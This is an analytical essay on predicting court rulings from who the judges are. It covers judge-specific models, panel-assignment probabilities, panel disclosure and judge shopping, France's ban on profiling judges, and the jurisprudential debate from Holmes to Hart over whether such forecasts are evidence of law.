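A forecaster can also predict eight of nine votes correctly and get the winner wrong, if the Court divides five to four and the one misjudged vote is the deciding one. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman 2026) also distinguishes predicting votes from predicting winners, and gives examples from that term. In *Trump v. Barbara*, press reports before and after the argument correctly suggested that the administration would lose its attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. Few could have named the coalition, since John Roberts wrote the opinion and justices from both ideological blocs supported the result. In *Chatrie*, the Associated Press reported after the argument that the Court seemed inclined to let police use the warrants. The justices then ruled six to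 three that obtaining the location records was a search, a result that one account called somewhat surprising.

### Models built around the judge

Another way to study how much knowing the judges helps is to give a model only their surnames. Masha Medvedeva and two colleagues did this in 2020 for the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether countries have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Zambrano reports that the model was right 65 percent of the time. The data contained equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would have been right half the time.

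Much of that 15-point gain may have nothing to do with the judges' attitudes. The judge elected from the accused country always sits on the case, so the surnames reveal which country is accused, and some countries violate the convention much more often than others. Because judges serve nine-year terms, the names also indicate roughly when the court decided. A better test would be to give a model the country, the date and the facts, and then measure whether adding the names improves its forecasts.

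The same research found that the choice of test cases can affect accuracy. Models using the text of judgments were right 75 percent of the time on average, but only 58 to 68 percent of the time when they had to forecast later cases from earlier ones. Even those figures relied on facts as the court had written them up after reaching its decision. *JURI SAYS*, a later system by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, addresses that weakness by forecasting from summaries that the court publishes early in a case, often years before it rules.

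#### One model per judge

Zambrano trained a separate model for each of thirteen French appeals judges and compared these specialist models with a generalist model trained on other judges' decisions. The cases concerned where children should live after their parents separate, a subject on which French law gives judges wide discretion. The data covered 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. A language model extracted the facts from the written judgments, such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted and whether there was a history of abuse.

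Performance was measured by an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses, averaged here over the three possible outcomes: living with the mother, with the father, or with both. In the second run, which used the same type of model for both and tested them on rulings by one judge in Lyon, the generalist scored 88.59 and the specialist 86.54. Zambrano puts first a comparison in which the best specialist scored 92.85 and the best generalist 82.63. That comparison is unfair because the models were tested on different cases: the specialist on 63 rulings by the Lyon judge, and the generalist on 2,376 rulings by hundreds of other judges.

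Zambrano also reports how the generalist did on every specialist's test cases. Across three types of model and thirteen judges, the specialist did better in 31 of 39 comparisons. Its average advantage was between 3 and 6 points, depending on the type of model. This is decent evidence that knowing the judge helps, though the true gain is probably smaller.

One reason is that siblings usually get the same ruling on the same facts. The test sets contain a fifth of each judge's rulings rather than a fifth of the cases, which suggests that one child's ruling could be in the training data and a sibling's in the test. This would help a specialist, which trained on that judge's families, but not the generalist, which never saw them. The facts also come from the judge's own account, written after the decision. A judge who has chosen the mother may well write more about her strengths, and a specialist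 could learn how that judge writes as well as how the judge decides.

Small test sets add noise. A model trained on a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92 when predicting the rulings of a judge in Saint-Denis, on an island in the Indian Ocean, while one trained on the Saint-Denis judge scored 85. The test had only 72 rulings, and it seems unlikely that the Besançon model had captured the Saint-Denis judge's thinking better.

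Even a perfect version of this study would not apply directly to the hiring filter, because the specialists learned from hundreds of rulings by one judge on one recurring question, while most American appeals judges have never ruled on anything quite like the filter. French law makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to predict their professional behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Zambrano therefore replaced the names with pseudonyms before linking them to any outcome.

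### Deciding a case and predicting a decision

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) shows why it can be a mistake to treat a language model's answer about how a case should come out as a forecast, as people often do. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and in whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent.

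GPT-4o followed precedent, and the sympathetic details made little difference to its decisions. The human judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like a human judge, but none worked. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently to such instructions. But using its decisions to forecast those of the 31 judges would have produced systematic errors, however good its legal reasoning was.

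The models in Stillwell and Harrington's study made the opposite mistake. They relied too much on politics when asked to predict the justices' votes, whereas GPT-4o, when asked to decide a case, gave precedent more weight than real judges did. Someone could ask a model whether the hiring filter satisfies the statute and, separately, how three named judges would probably vote. If the answers differ, it is worth checking whether the predicted votes are based on evidence of those judges' views on employment tests or only on who appointed them.

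### Signs of too much ideology

A forecaster can rely too heavily on ideology and still have a respectable accuracy score. These checks work for people as well as for models:

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| Predicts many more party-line splits than actually happen | Count predicted and actual splits in later cases |
| Gets votes right but adds little on winners | Score both against the base rate and against a rule that uses ideology alone |
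| Gives the same forecast when the legal facts change | Rewrite the facts and keep the judges |
| Changes the forecast with the panel even when precedent settles the question | Try different panels on settled cases |
| Gives single-party panels probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent | Check calibration separately for each kind of panel |
| Misses votes that follow a judge's legal philosophy against the judge's politics | Pick out such cases before the ruling and score them separately |
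| Does well only on the period it was trained on | Test on later cases |

The easiest way to check whether a forecast takes the case into account is to change the facts. In the applicant's challenge to the hiring filter, the company's chances should improve before any panel if it could show exactly why gaps in work history matter to scheduling. A forecaster who gives the applicant a 70 percent chance before three liberal judges with or without that evidence is predicting from the judges alone.

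The lawyer who started at 40 percent moved to 20 percent for a panel of three conservatives and 70 percent for three liberals. That 50-point spread is wider than both the 44-point gap in the older sex discrimination cases and the 22-point gap in recent published decisions. Unless the lawyer knows something about these particular judges, 30 and 55 percent would be easier to defend, and a mixed panel should move the estimate by only a few points.

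## Forecasting before the judges are known

An appeals court will not have assigned a panel when the manager tells the agent to run the hiring filter. A rejected applicant must first take the complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and then sue, and either side can usually appeal only after a final judgment. *Mobley v. Workday* began in 2023 and was still before the trial judge in November 2026. The agent's forecast therefore has to cover every panel that might hear the case, including panels with judges who have not been appointed yet.

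### Working through the draw

Suppose the company is in a circuit with twelve appeals judges, seven appointed by Republicans and five by Democrats. They can form 220 different panels of three. Suppose also that a panel's chance of holding the filter unlawful depends on its mix of appointees, at the invented rates in the table. The last column shows how many rulings against the filter to expect if every panel decided the case once.

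| Panel | Possible panels | Chance of holding the filter unlawful | Expected rulings against the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 35 | 0.35 | 12.25 |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 105 | 0.45 | 47.25 |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 70 | 0.60 | 42 |
| Three Democratic appointees | 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| All panels | 220 | | 109 |

If every panel is equally likely, the forecast before the draw is 109 out of 220, or about 0.50. Learning the panel changes it to between 0.35 and 0.75. The forecast reaches 0.75 only with three Democratic appointees, which happens in one draw in 22. Four draws in five produce a mixed panel, which changes the forecast to 0.45 or 0.60. The average change is about nine percentage points.

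The gain in accuracy is smaller than those moves suggest. A well-calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score (the average squared error) of p(1 − p). Before the draw that is 0.250. After the draw it is the average over the panels:

(35 × 0.2275 + 105 × 0.2475 + 70 × 0.24 + 10 × 0.1875) / 220 = 0.239

In this example, a forecaster who waits years to learn the panel reduces the expected error by about 4 percent. The example also overstates the benefit of waiting, because its 40-point spread between single-party panels is nearly twice the gap in recent published decisions.

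Better evidence about the filter could easily matter more than the panel draw. Suppose the company commissions a study showing why gaps in work history matter to scheduling, and the study lowers all four rates by 15 points. The forecast before the draw falls to about 0.35, which is as good for the company as a certain panel of three Republican appointees under the original facts. The company can order the study now, but it can't control the draw.

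#### When a judge leaves

If one Republican appointee retires and a Democratic president fills the seat, the court has six appointees of each party, and the possible panels divide 20, 90, 90 and 20. With the same four rates, the forecast rises to about 0.53, although neither Title VII nor the precedents have changed.

The chance of a ruling against the filter rises by only about 3.4 points because any one judge sits on a quarter of the panels. When the new judge sits, the chance is 10 or 15 points higher than it would have been with the old judge, and about 13.6 points higher on average. A composition-blind forecast, which does not account for who will decide the case, would not change.

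An agent forecasting several years ahead can't know who will retire. If it gives this retirement and replacement a 40 percent chance, the forecast is about 0.51. But a Republican president might instead replace a Democratic appointee, which would lower the forecast to 0.46. These possibilities nearly cancel out unless the agent knows something about which judges are close to retirement and who will win the next presidential election.

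Counting only the active judges can cause an error of similar size. Under the Eighth Circuit's *Internal Operating Procedures* (2024), senior judges, district judges and visitors from other circuits also hear appeals. If three senior Republican appointees sat as often as everyone else on the invented court, the forecast would be 0.46 rather than 0.50. A forecaster should therefore count how often each judge, active or not, has sat recently.

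#### Adding a higher court

The panel may not have the last word. Suppose a higher court would hold the filter unlawful with probability 0.30, which is also an invented figure, and that it reviews a share r of panel rulings regardless of who won. The forecast of the final result is then:

(1 − r) × 0.50 + r × 0.30

If the higher court reviews 5 percent of rulings, the forecast is 0.49, and the higher court's views hardly matter. If it reviews half of them, the forecast is 0.40.

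Whether the higher court reviews a ruling probably depends on who won. A court that would uphold the filter has little reason to hear a case in which the panel has already upheld it. If the higher court took half of the rulings against the filter and none of the rulings in its favour, the forecast would fall to 0.32. A forecaster could also count the higher court's influence twice, because panels may already rule more cautiously for fear of reversal, and rates estimated from their past decisions would include that caution.

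For the first appellate ruling on a hiring filter, 5 percent is a more sensible starting estimate of the chance of Supreme Court review than 50 percent, because no other circuit will have disagreed with the ruling yet. The chance would rise if a second circuit reached the opposite result or if the federal government asked the Court to hear the case.

Which court's views matter most therefore depends on the stage the question has reached. In the applicant's own lawsuit, the district judge rules first, and that ruling may be the last if the parties settle. For other employers in the circuit, the first published panel decision matters most. The politics of later panels should matter much less, so a forecaster should then look to the full circuit court and the Supreme Court. A company that hires nationwide needs a separate forecast for each circuit until the Supreme Court settles the question.

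Courts normally apply their reading of a statute to conduct from before the ruling, so judges who join the bench in 2029 could decide whether the company broke the law through what the agent did in 2026. The pool of possible judges is therefore wider than the court's current membership, which is one more reason to keep a forecast made now fairly close to the middle.

### When courts name the panel

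Each court of appeals chooses when to tell the parties which judges will hear their case, and the timing differs by weeks. The D.C. Circuit gives some of the longest notice. Stiglitz reports about two months, but that figure comes from the Federal Judicial Center's *Case Management Procedures in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, which describes practice in 2010 and 2011. The D.C. Circuit (2025) now posts the judges' names on its website, usually 30 days before argument, and does not disclose them earlier.

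The Eighth Circuit publishes its calendar about a month before argument. At the other extreme, the Fourth Circuit told lawyers in its *Tentative Calendar Order* (2026), issued in July for an argument in late October, that they would not learn the panel until the morning of argument. The Seventh Circuit's *Special Notice to Counsel Who Will Present Oral Argument* and the Federal Circuit's *Daily Schedule* describe similar practices. *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields, lists when several courts in between disclose their panels.

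| Court of appeals | When the parties learn the panel |
|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit | Usually 30 days before argument |
| Eighth Circuit | About a month before the session |
| Third Circuit | 18 days before the panel's first sitting day |
| First and Fifth Circuits | A week before the session |
| Second Circuit | About a week before argument |
| Fourth Circuit | The morning of argument |
| Seventh Circuit | By 9 a.m. on the day |
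| Federal Circuit | One hour before argument |

Even the D.C. Circuit, which gives the longest notice, posts the judges' names far too late for the company. By then the filter may have been sorting applications for years, and the lawyers have usually filed their briefs.

In a few situations, lawyers know the judges sooner. If the Supreme Court sends a case back to the D.C. Circuit, the same panel gets it again. A panel that has studied the merits closely while ruling on a motion can decide to keep the case, and a panel that already has one appeal may take a related one. An employer whose filter resembles one already on appeal might learn its judges early, but only after the dispute has reached the court.

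The D.C. Circuit ordinarily forms its panels long before it assigns them cases. The clerk assigns judges to sitting days for a whole term and tries to have each pair of active judges sit together for the same number of weeks. A computer program then schedules the appeals, generally oldest first, while checking for recusals and a reasonable mix of cases. Someone who saw the judges' calendar in September wouldn't know which panel would hear a particular hiring case in March.

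#### Early notice and settlement

The D.C. Circuit used to name the panel earlier than it does now, when it set the date for argument and before the parties had filed their briefs. The Race to the Bottom's *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals* reproduces part of a 1998 letter in which Harry Edwards, then the chief judge, explained the policy. Edwards gave the parties' convenience as the main reason, but added that some parties might settle to avoid certain panels, which would reduce the court's workload.

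In a letter about the policy of announcing panels early, Edwards, who later criticised the research on judges' politics, called it a false assumption that the panel predicted the result. He added, "We were happy to accommodate those who might thus settle their cases." The judges did not know whether the policy had produced more settlements. Jordan (2007), in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, found some signs that it had, but described the effect as "far from dramatic".

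The invented court suggests one reason the effect might be small. Suppose the applicant's claim is worth $200,000 if it succeeds. At a 0.50 probability of success, its expected value is $100,000. A panel with two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee lowers that to $90,000, and a panel with the opposite mix raises it to $120,000. If both sides interpret the news the same way, the appropriate settlement amount changes, but neither side has a much stronger reason to settle than before. The news encourages settlement most when the two sides' estimates were far apart and the panel brings them closer together.

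The court later moved to 30 days' notice, and The Race to the Bottom found no public explanation for the change. It probably weakened whatever effect the policy had on settlements, since the parties now learn who is on the panel after paying for most of the work of an appeal.

Judge Frank Easterbrook has defended the Seventh Circuit's practice of waiting until the day of argument to name the panel. Easterbrook argued that lawyers should prepare to face "the circuit as a whole" because opinions represent the court rather than their individual authors. The law professor J. Robert Brown disagreed, arguing that if a court keeps the panel secret, outsiders can't tell whether a judge has been replaced after the case was assigned, and bias could affect the choice of a replacement. Brown also thought that naming the panel late favoured lawyers who regularly argue in the circuit and large firms that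 can research three judges in a morning.

Stiglitz proposes using the date when judges are disclosed to control how predictable the courts are. Earlier notice would help parties forecast and settle, and later notice would push more of them to argue their cases in full. Courts need some parties to do so, because if parties abandoned every case with a poor forecast, judges would have fewer chances to reconsider old rulings, and models would have fewer new rulings to learn from. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, for example, Thurgood Marshall doubted that the Supreme Court was ready to end school segregation, and a model trained on the Court's earlier decisions would quite likely have forecast defeat.

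### Choosing the court

A plaintiff who doesn't yet know the panel can still influence who decides the case by choosing where to sue, which lawyers call forum shopping. Under Title VII, a rejected job applicant can sue in any federal district in the state where the discrimination allegedly happened, in the district where the employer keeps the relevant records, or in the district where the applicant would have worked. If the company is based in one circuit and the job was in another, the applicant may be able to choose between two courts of appeals.

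Suppose the second circuit also has twelve judges, but nine are Democratic appointees. With the same invented rates for each kind of panel, the chance of a ruling against the filter is about 0.64, compared with 0.50 in the first circuit. Suing in the second circuit therefore raises the applicant's chance of winning by 14 points, more than the nine points by which learning the panel changes the forecast on average. If a company could be sued in either circuit, a forecaster should give more weight to the second, because plaintiffs' lawyers can make the same comparison and would prefer to file there.

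The circuits may also differ in their older precedents on employment tests, which could help or hurt the applicant regardless of the judges' politics. Some applicants have no real choice of where to sue, because they live, applied and would have worked in one place. A forecaster who knows where the company recruits can usually work out whether most applicants have a choice.

#### Courthouses with one judge

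Judge shopping goes further, because the plaintiff picks a particular trial judge. Most district courts assign cases at random among several judges, but many are divided geographically, and some assign each case to a judge in the division where it was filed. In a rural division with one judge, a plaintiff can know who will hear the case before writing the complaint. A forecast based on the judge's identity is then possible months in advance. Only the plaintiff can use it, though, and any appeal still goes to a panel that nobody has chosen.

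The Judicial Conference, the policymaking body of the federal courts, tried to curb judge shopping in March 2024. In the U.S. Courts announcement of the policy, Judge Robert Conrad, the Conference's secretary, argued that random assignment deters judge shopping, promotes impartiality and supports public confidence. The Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* recommends that a court draw from the judges of the whole district when a civil suit seeks to block or compel government action across a state or the country. To do this, a court can assign all cases district-wide, assign only certain types of case that way, or have the judge in a single-judge division share cases with colleagues elsewhere.

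The policy would not apply to an ordinary suit over the hiring filter, such as an applicant suing a private company for lost wages. The ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reported that courts may still assign a case to the only judge in a division if the case doesn't seek to bar or mandate state or federal action. The policy would apply if a trade association sued to block a federal rule on hiring software, and that case could decide the future of many filters at once.

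The Judicial Conference's policy on random case assignment is not binding. By statute, each district court divides its cases among its own judges, and the Conference said only what they "should" do. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, described objections from a senator, a few judges and a law professor, who believed the policy would stop Texas from choosing judges for its challenges to federal agencies. The blog responded that every federal court already assigns cases randomly as a rule, with limited exceptions, such as for related cases and the parties' convenience.

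Judge shopping continues more than two years later. Fanone (2026) reports in *Trump's DOJ Lost in Five Cities* that the Northern District of Texas still assigns cases by courthouse, and that several of its courthouses have one judge. Michael Fanone, a commentator hostile to the Trump administration, was relaying *New York Times* reporting that the Justice Department had steered major parts of its agenda to the district after losing elsewhere. Reed O'Connor, a George W. Bush appointee who is now the district's chief judge, is named repeatedly. KERA News covered the same concern locally in *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026).

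Daniel and Alex Klerman have measured forum shopping and judge shopping in lawsuits over the Biden and Trump administrations' immigration policies. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), they found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for favourable courts, but only conservative plaintiffs shopped for individual judges. Geography may partly explain the difference. A liberal plaintiff can file in a large city where most judges are Democratic appointees and accept a random draw among them, while the single-judge divisions that have attracted the most attention are in Texas.

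The Klermans also looked at whether the 2024 policy or *Trump v. CASA* (2025) had curbed forum or judge shopping. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court held that district judges generally can't block a federal policy for people who are not parties to the case, which should have made a friendly judge less valuable. On the limited evidence so far, they found that neither change had curbed the practice. A Republican senator has since introduced a bill on judge shopping, but court observers doubt it would change much, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

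### France's ban on profiling judges

The French ban that led Zambrano to use pseudonyms dates from the justice reform law of 23 March 2019. It prohibits any reuse of judges' and court clerks' identity data with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The wording comes from *Amendement n° 1425* by Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018), which took the five-year maximum sentence from the offence of collecting personal data by unfair means.

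France was then preparing to put its court decisions online for public download, with the judges' names left in. Terlier and colleagues accepted publication of the names but opposed using them to rank judges. They wanted to prevent claims that one judge is harsher than another, or rules for women more often than for men. The Assemblée nationale also published a stricter proposal from the committee stage, which would have barred all reuse of judges' names. Its sponsors acknowledged that no European country concealed the names at the time.

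France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban on 21 March 2019. It accepted that profiles of judges could expose them to pressure and lead litigants to choose courts strategically, distorting the system. The events in Texas partly support this concern, although plaintiffs there did not need data analysis to learn how the only judge in a small courthouse tends to rule.

One objection to the ban is that it protects judges from findings the public has good reason to want. If a judge in family cases favoured mothers over fathers on the same facts, the parents would want to know. Defenders can reply that crude rankings mislead, since a judge who hears more serious crimes will impose longer sentences. But a careful study can compare judges who receive similar cases, and the ban makes no exception for such studies.

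It also doesn't restrict informal knowledge. A lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for twenty years can legally tell a client what to expect, but a newcomer is not allowed to compile the same information from published rulings. Brown's complaint about secret panels applies here too, because established firms keep an advantage that open data might have reduced.

The ban may prevent less forecasting than one would expect from its penalty. Most French judges enter a career service through competitive examinations, so forecasters can't use the party of an appointing president. French courts also reveal less about individual votes. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, allows no dissents, as Stiglitz notes, so the names on its judgments don't show which members agreed. Data that names judges would therefore reveal most about those who sit alone.

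The words "purpose or effect" are the difficult part of the ban for developers of language models. A company might train a model on French judgments with no interest in any particular judge, and the model might still learn that rulings bearing a certain judge's name tend to favour landlords. If users then asked it how that judge would rule, the company could have trouble arguing that the ban didn't apply. Removing the names before training would be safer. A composition-blind forecast, based on the facts, the statute and past rulings without the judges' names, should remain lawful.

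The ban still appears to be in force. It is in article L. 111-13 of the code governing France's ordinary courts, and an official report published by Vie publique treats that article as the current law on what courts must remove from published decisions. The report proposes giving professional users fuller versions of the decisions under agreements with the Court of Cassation.

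## Is a prediction about particular judges evidence of what the law is?

French law treats profiles of judges as a threat to the courts, but it does not settle whether such a profile reveals anything about the law. Suppose a circuit announces that three Democratic appointees will hear the challenge to the hiring filter, and the company's lawyer raises the estimated chance of a ruling against the filter from 40 to 55 percent. The lawyer has learned something about the company's prospects, but legal theorists disagree about whether this is also evidence of what Title VII means.

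### Law as prophecy

The argument that the lawyer has learned something about the law starts with Holmes's 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, which is behind the prediction theory. Holmes asked the audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. The bad man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, not what textbook writers deduce from principles of reason. Holmes largely agreed with him, and defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

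Holmes also explained which facts belong in a prediction. A lawyer leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the courts will act the same way whatever the client wore. By that test, the judges' political party belongs in the prediction about the filter, because it changes the probable result.

Holmes's account of hard cases supports the same conclusion. He argued that a judgement about competing policies lies behind the logical form of an opinion. Where nobody can measure those policies exactly, he wrote, a decision can only "embody the preference of a given body in a given time and place". A panel may do the same when it interprets the words "business necessity". Holmes also thought that even if all law came from a despotic and whimsical emperor, students of law would still look for some order in the emperor's rulings.

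But Holmes wanted to base prophecies on statutes, treatises and six hundred years of reported cases rather than on judges' biographies, and to condense those prophecies into general rules. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns against reading later theories back into the lecture and argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. Holmes supplied the premise for treating a forecast about particular judges as law, but he did not propose such forecasts himself.

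Jerome Frank, a New York lawyer, came much closer to proposing them. In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), he called the judge's personality the pivotal factor in how courts apply the law. He held that the law on any particular dispute is either a past decision about that dispute or a guess about a future one. On this account, no law exists yet on the company's filter, and anything that improves the guess, including gossip about the judges, counts as legal research.

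Frank would not have relied much on a judge's party, because he thought the decisive influences were often too individual for political labels to capture. A judge might react badly to men with beards, or to a witness whose cough brought back an unpleasant memory. If Frank was right, nobody can collect most of the information needed for a good forecast.

### Hart's scorer

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher, gave the best-known reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A judge deciding the filter case can't find out what the statute requires by predicting their own ruling. If "the filter is unlawful" meant only "I will rule against it", the judge would be right whichever way they ruled. Holmes sat on the highest court of Massachusetts when he gave the lecture, and predicting his own votes would not have helped him decide how to cast them. Judges use a legal rule as a reason for a ruling, and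 other people use it to criticise the ruling.

Hart pointed out that a man can have a legal duty to report for military service even if he has fled the country or bribed the court, and so has no chance of being punished. If law were only a forecast of what courts will do, a company could make its conduct lawful by bribing the three judges on its panel. A defender of Holmes could limit the forecast to honest courts. An honest court is one that decides on proper grounds, so the defender would then have to explain what those grounds are without relying on another forecast.

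Hart compared courts to the official scorer in a game. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. When they appoint a scorer, the scorer's rulings become final, but the rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. Hart contrasted this with a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses to do.

A baseball pitcher can benefit from knowing that an umpire calls strikes on pitches slightly wide of the plate, but the umpire's habit doesn't change the rule. Similarly, knowing how particular judges lean can help a lawyer predict a ruling without changing what the law is. Hart accepted that if officials ignored a rule often enough, and the players put up with it, they would be playing a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Federal appeals seem to be some way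 from that, since most of them would probably come out the same way before any panel.

Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025) draws a similar distinction while defending textualism. A despot who always rules in his own interest may be easy to predict, but he isn't predictable in the sense that matters to law, because he can change course whenever he likes. People also can't read his mind before they act, as they can read a statute. The same is true of Holmes's emperor, even if his whims follow a pattern.

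The distinction complicates attempts to measure how well the law guides people. Many legal philosophers, including Hart, hold that law must be knowable in advance so that people can plan around it. Stiglitz therefore proposes using a model's accuracy to identify where the law guides conduct well and where judges have too much discretion. For instance, cases on criminal procedure were hard to predict, while those on the power of the courts were fairly easy.

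However, the same model did very well on the controversial June decisions, apparently because many of them divide the justices along ideological lines. Someone who can predict a ruling only by knowing the justices' politics gets little guidance from the law. An accurate prediction shows that the court's behaviour has a pattern, but it takes further evidence to show that the pattern comes from legal rules.

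#### When the rule runs out

Hart's comparison with a scorer works less well for unsettled law. Hart thought every rule has a clear core and an uncertain edge. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly excludes cars, but it may not settle whether someone can ride through on roller skates. At the edge, judges have to choose, much as legislators do. If the filter falls at the uncertain edge of "business necessity," a panel could rule either way without being mistaken. The company can then use a forecast to estimate what the law will probably become, since the law does not yet provide an answer.

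Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most prominent critic, denied that judges have this much freedom. He argued that even in a hard case one answer usually fits the statute and past decisions best, and that judges have a duty to look for it. If he is right, the panel can be wrong about the filter, and even a perfectly accurate forecast may predict a mistaken decision.

Neither view makes the panel's politics part of the existing law. But Hart's view gives the company a practical reason to care about them, since the panel's choice would normally apply to what the company has already done.

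### Forecasts by lower courts

Hart's point about judges predicting their own decisions applies fully only to the highest court. A district judge can predict what the court of appeals will do, and appeals judges can predict what the Supreme Court will do. Some judges have treated making these predictions as their job.

In *Spector Motor Service v. Walsh* (1943), an interstate trucking company challenged a Connecticut tax before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. A long line of Supreme Court decisions favoured the company, but Judges Charles Clark and Jerome Frank saw signs in other cases that the Supreme Court was changing its mind, and they upheld the tax.

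The third judge, Learned Hand, dissented. He agreed that a lower court need not wait for a formal overruling when the change is plainly coming, but he didn't think it was coming here. He wrote that a lower court should not anticipate a doctrine that "may be in the womb of time, but whose birth is distant", and that its duty is "to divine, as best it can," how the appeal would come out.

Hand and the majority were both forecasting, but they disagreed about how soon the change would come. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Spector Motor Co. v. McLaughlin* (1944), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the lower-court majority had "ventured the prophecy" of a new course. The Court set the judgment aside so that Connecticut's own courts could first interpret the tax. In 1951 it ruled for the company and against Connecticut, as Hand had expected. The Court overruled that decision in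 *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), so Clark and Frank had foreseen the new doctrine, but more than thirty years too early to help Connecticut in this case.

Evan Caminker, a law professor, gives a qualified defence of lower courts forecasting how higher courts will rule in *Precedent and Prediction* (1994). A lower court that issues a ruling the higher court will almost certainly reverse makes the parties pay for an appeal, and the poorer side may run out of money before the appeal is decided. Trial judges who forecast the same higher court's decisions should also reach more uniform results than judges who each follow their own views.

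A post on The Volokh Conspiracy suggests how judges could consider predictions and still exercise independent judgement. A lower-court judge might have one duty to get the law right and another to avoid wasting people's time and money on rulings that won't last. On this theory, a likely reversal gives the judge a reason to rule for the applicant, but it isn't evidence that the applicant is right. A doctor might similarly follow a hospital policy they think is mistaken, to spare the patient a delay.

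Michael Dorf opposed forecasts tied to individual judges in *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995). The rule of law is supposed to mean that people live under general rules rather than the preferences of whoever holds office. In the invented circuit of twelve judges, replacing one Republican appointee raised the chance of a ruling against the filter from 0.50 to about 0.53. If a trial judge treated that probability as the law, the filter would have become slightly more unlawful when the Senate confirmed the new judge, without anyone having offered an argument that litigants could answer.

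A forecast based on how courts have generally read "business necessity" gives both parties something to argue about. The company can show that its filter differs from the tests in the older cases, but it can't dispute that a Democrat appointed the new judge. So although every forecast depends on judges' behaviour in the end, leaving out their names does more than hide the problem.

A trial court that relied heavily on forecasts would also be less helpful to appeals judges, who learn from trial judges' independent reasoning and would learn much less from an opinion predicting their own votes. Stiglitz raises a related worry that people who rely too much on predictions may let them displace the reasoning of the courts that have the authority to decide.

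### Counting the justices in *Barnette*

The most famous lower-court forecast appears in *Barnette v. West Virginia State Board of Ed* (1942), from the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia. In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the Supreme Court had ruled eight to one that schools could expel Jehovah's Witnesses who refused to salute the flag. West Virginia then made the salute compulsory, and Witness families sued. A special three-judge court heard the case, and John Parker, an appeals judge, wrote the opinion.

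Parker accepted that lower courts must ordinarily follow the Supreme Court even when they disagree with it. But seven of the justices who had decided *Gobitis* were still on the Court, and four of them had publicly called the decision unsound. Harlan Stone had dissented from it. Hugo Black, William O. Douglas and Frank Murphy had joined the majority, but in June 1942 they announced that they had been wrong in a dissent in *Jones v. City of Opelika*, a case about taxes on selling religious literature. Parker also noted that the *Opelika* majority had distinguished *Gobitis* when it could have relied on it.

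The three judges blocked enforcement of the salute rule against children with religious objections. The Federal Judicial Center says Parker predicted that the Supreme Court would overturn *Gobitis*. The Court did so in June 1943 by a vote of six to three, according to FIRE's *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*.

The count was not conclusive, because four votes are not a majority of nine. Robert Jackson had joined the Court after *Gobitis*, and one seat had just become vacant. If those two votes were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least one more vote against the salute was 75 percent. Jackson, who had voted against the Witnesses in *Opelika*, and Wiley Rutledge, who filled the vacancy, both voted against the salute, and Jackson wrote the opinion. The seven justices in Parker's count divided four to three, as their published positions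 had suggested.

#### Errors or votes?

Parker's count could be evidence of a legal error in *Gobitis*, or only of how many votes the families would get. The opinion supports the first reading when it describes judicial decisions as "but evidences of the law and not the law itself", which is nearly the opposite of Holmes's view. If decisions are evidence, a retraction should weaken them, much as it weakens a scientific paper. Three justices had studied the question, voted, and then admitted a mistake when they could have said nothing. Their admission would still have been some evidence of an error if all three had retired the next day and could no longer vote.

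Parker's count fits a tally of votes better than a survey of expert opinion. He left out Charles Evans Hughes and James McReynolds, two members of the *Gobitis* majority who had since retired from the Court. With them included, four of the nine justices who heard the case thought it wrong, and five had never said so. Retirement would be no reason to leave them out of a survey of expert opinion about the flag salute, but someone counting votes would have to.

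But Parker counted only votes that justices had explained in published opinions. If the president had instead replaced three supporters of *Gobitis* with people who were known to sympathise with religious minorities but had written nothing about the flag salute, an overruling might have been just as likely. It is hard to imagine Parker relying on that likelihood in an opinion.

Parker also used the count only to explain why *Gobitis* no longer bound the court. He spent most of the opinion arguing the constitutional question directly. He reasoned that judges can't decide whether a religious belief is reasonable, that a government may override one only to prevent a clear danger to the public, and that a few children refusing to salute posed no such danger. The Supreme Court reached the same result mainly through freedom of speech, so the count predicted the outcome but not the Court's reasoning.

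### What courts allow

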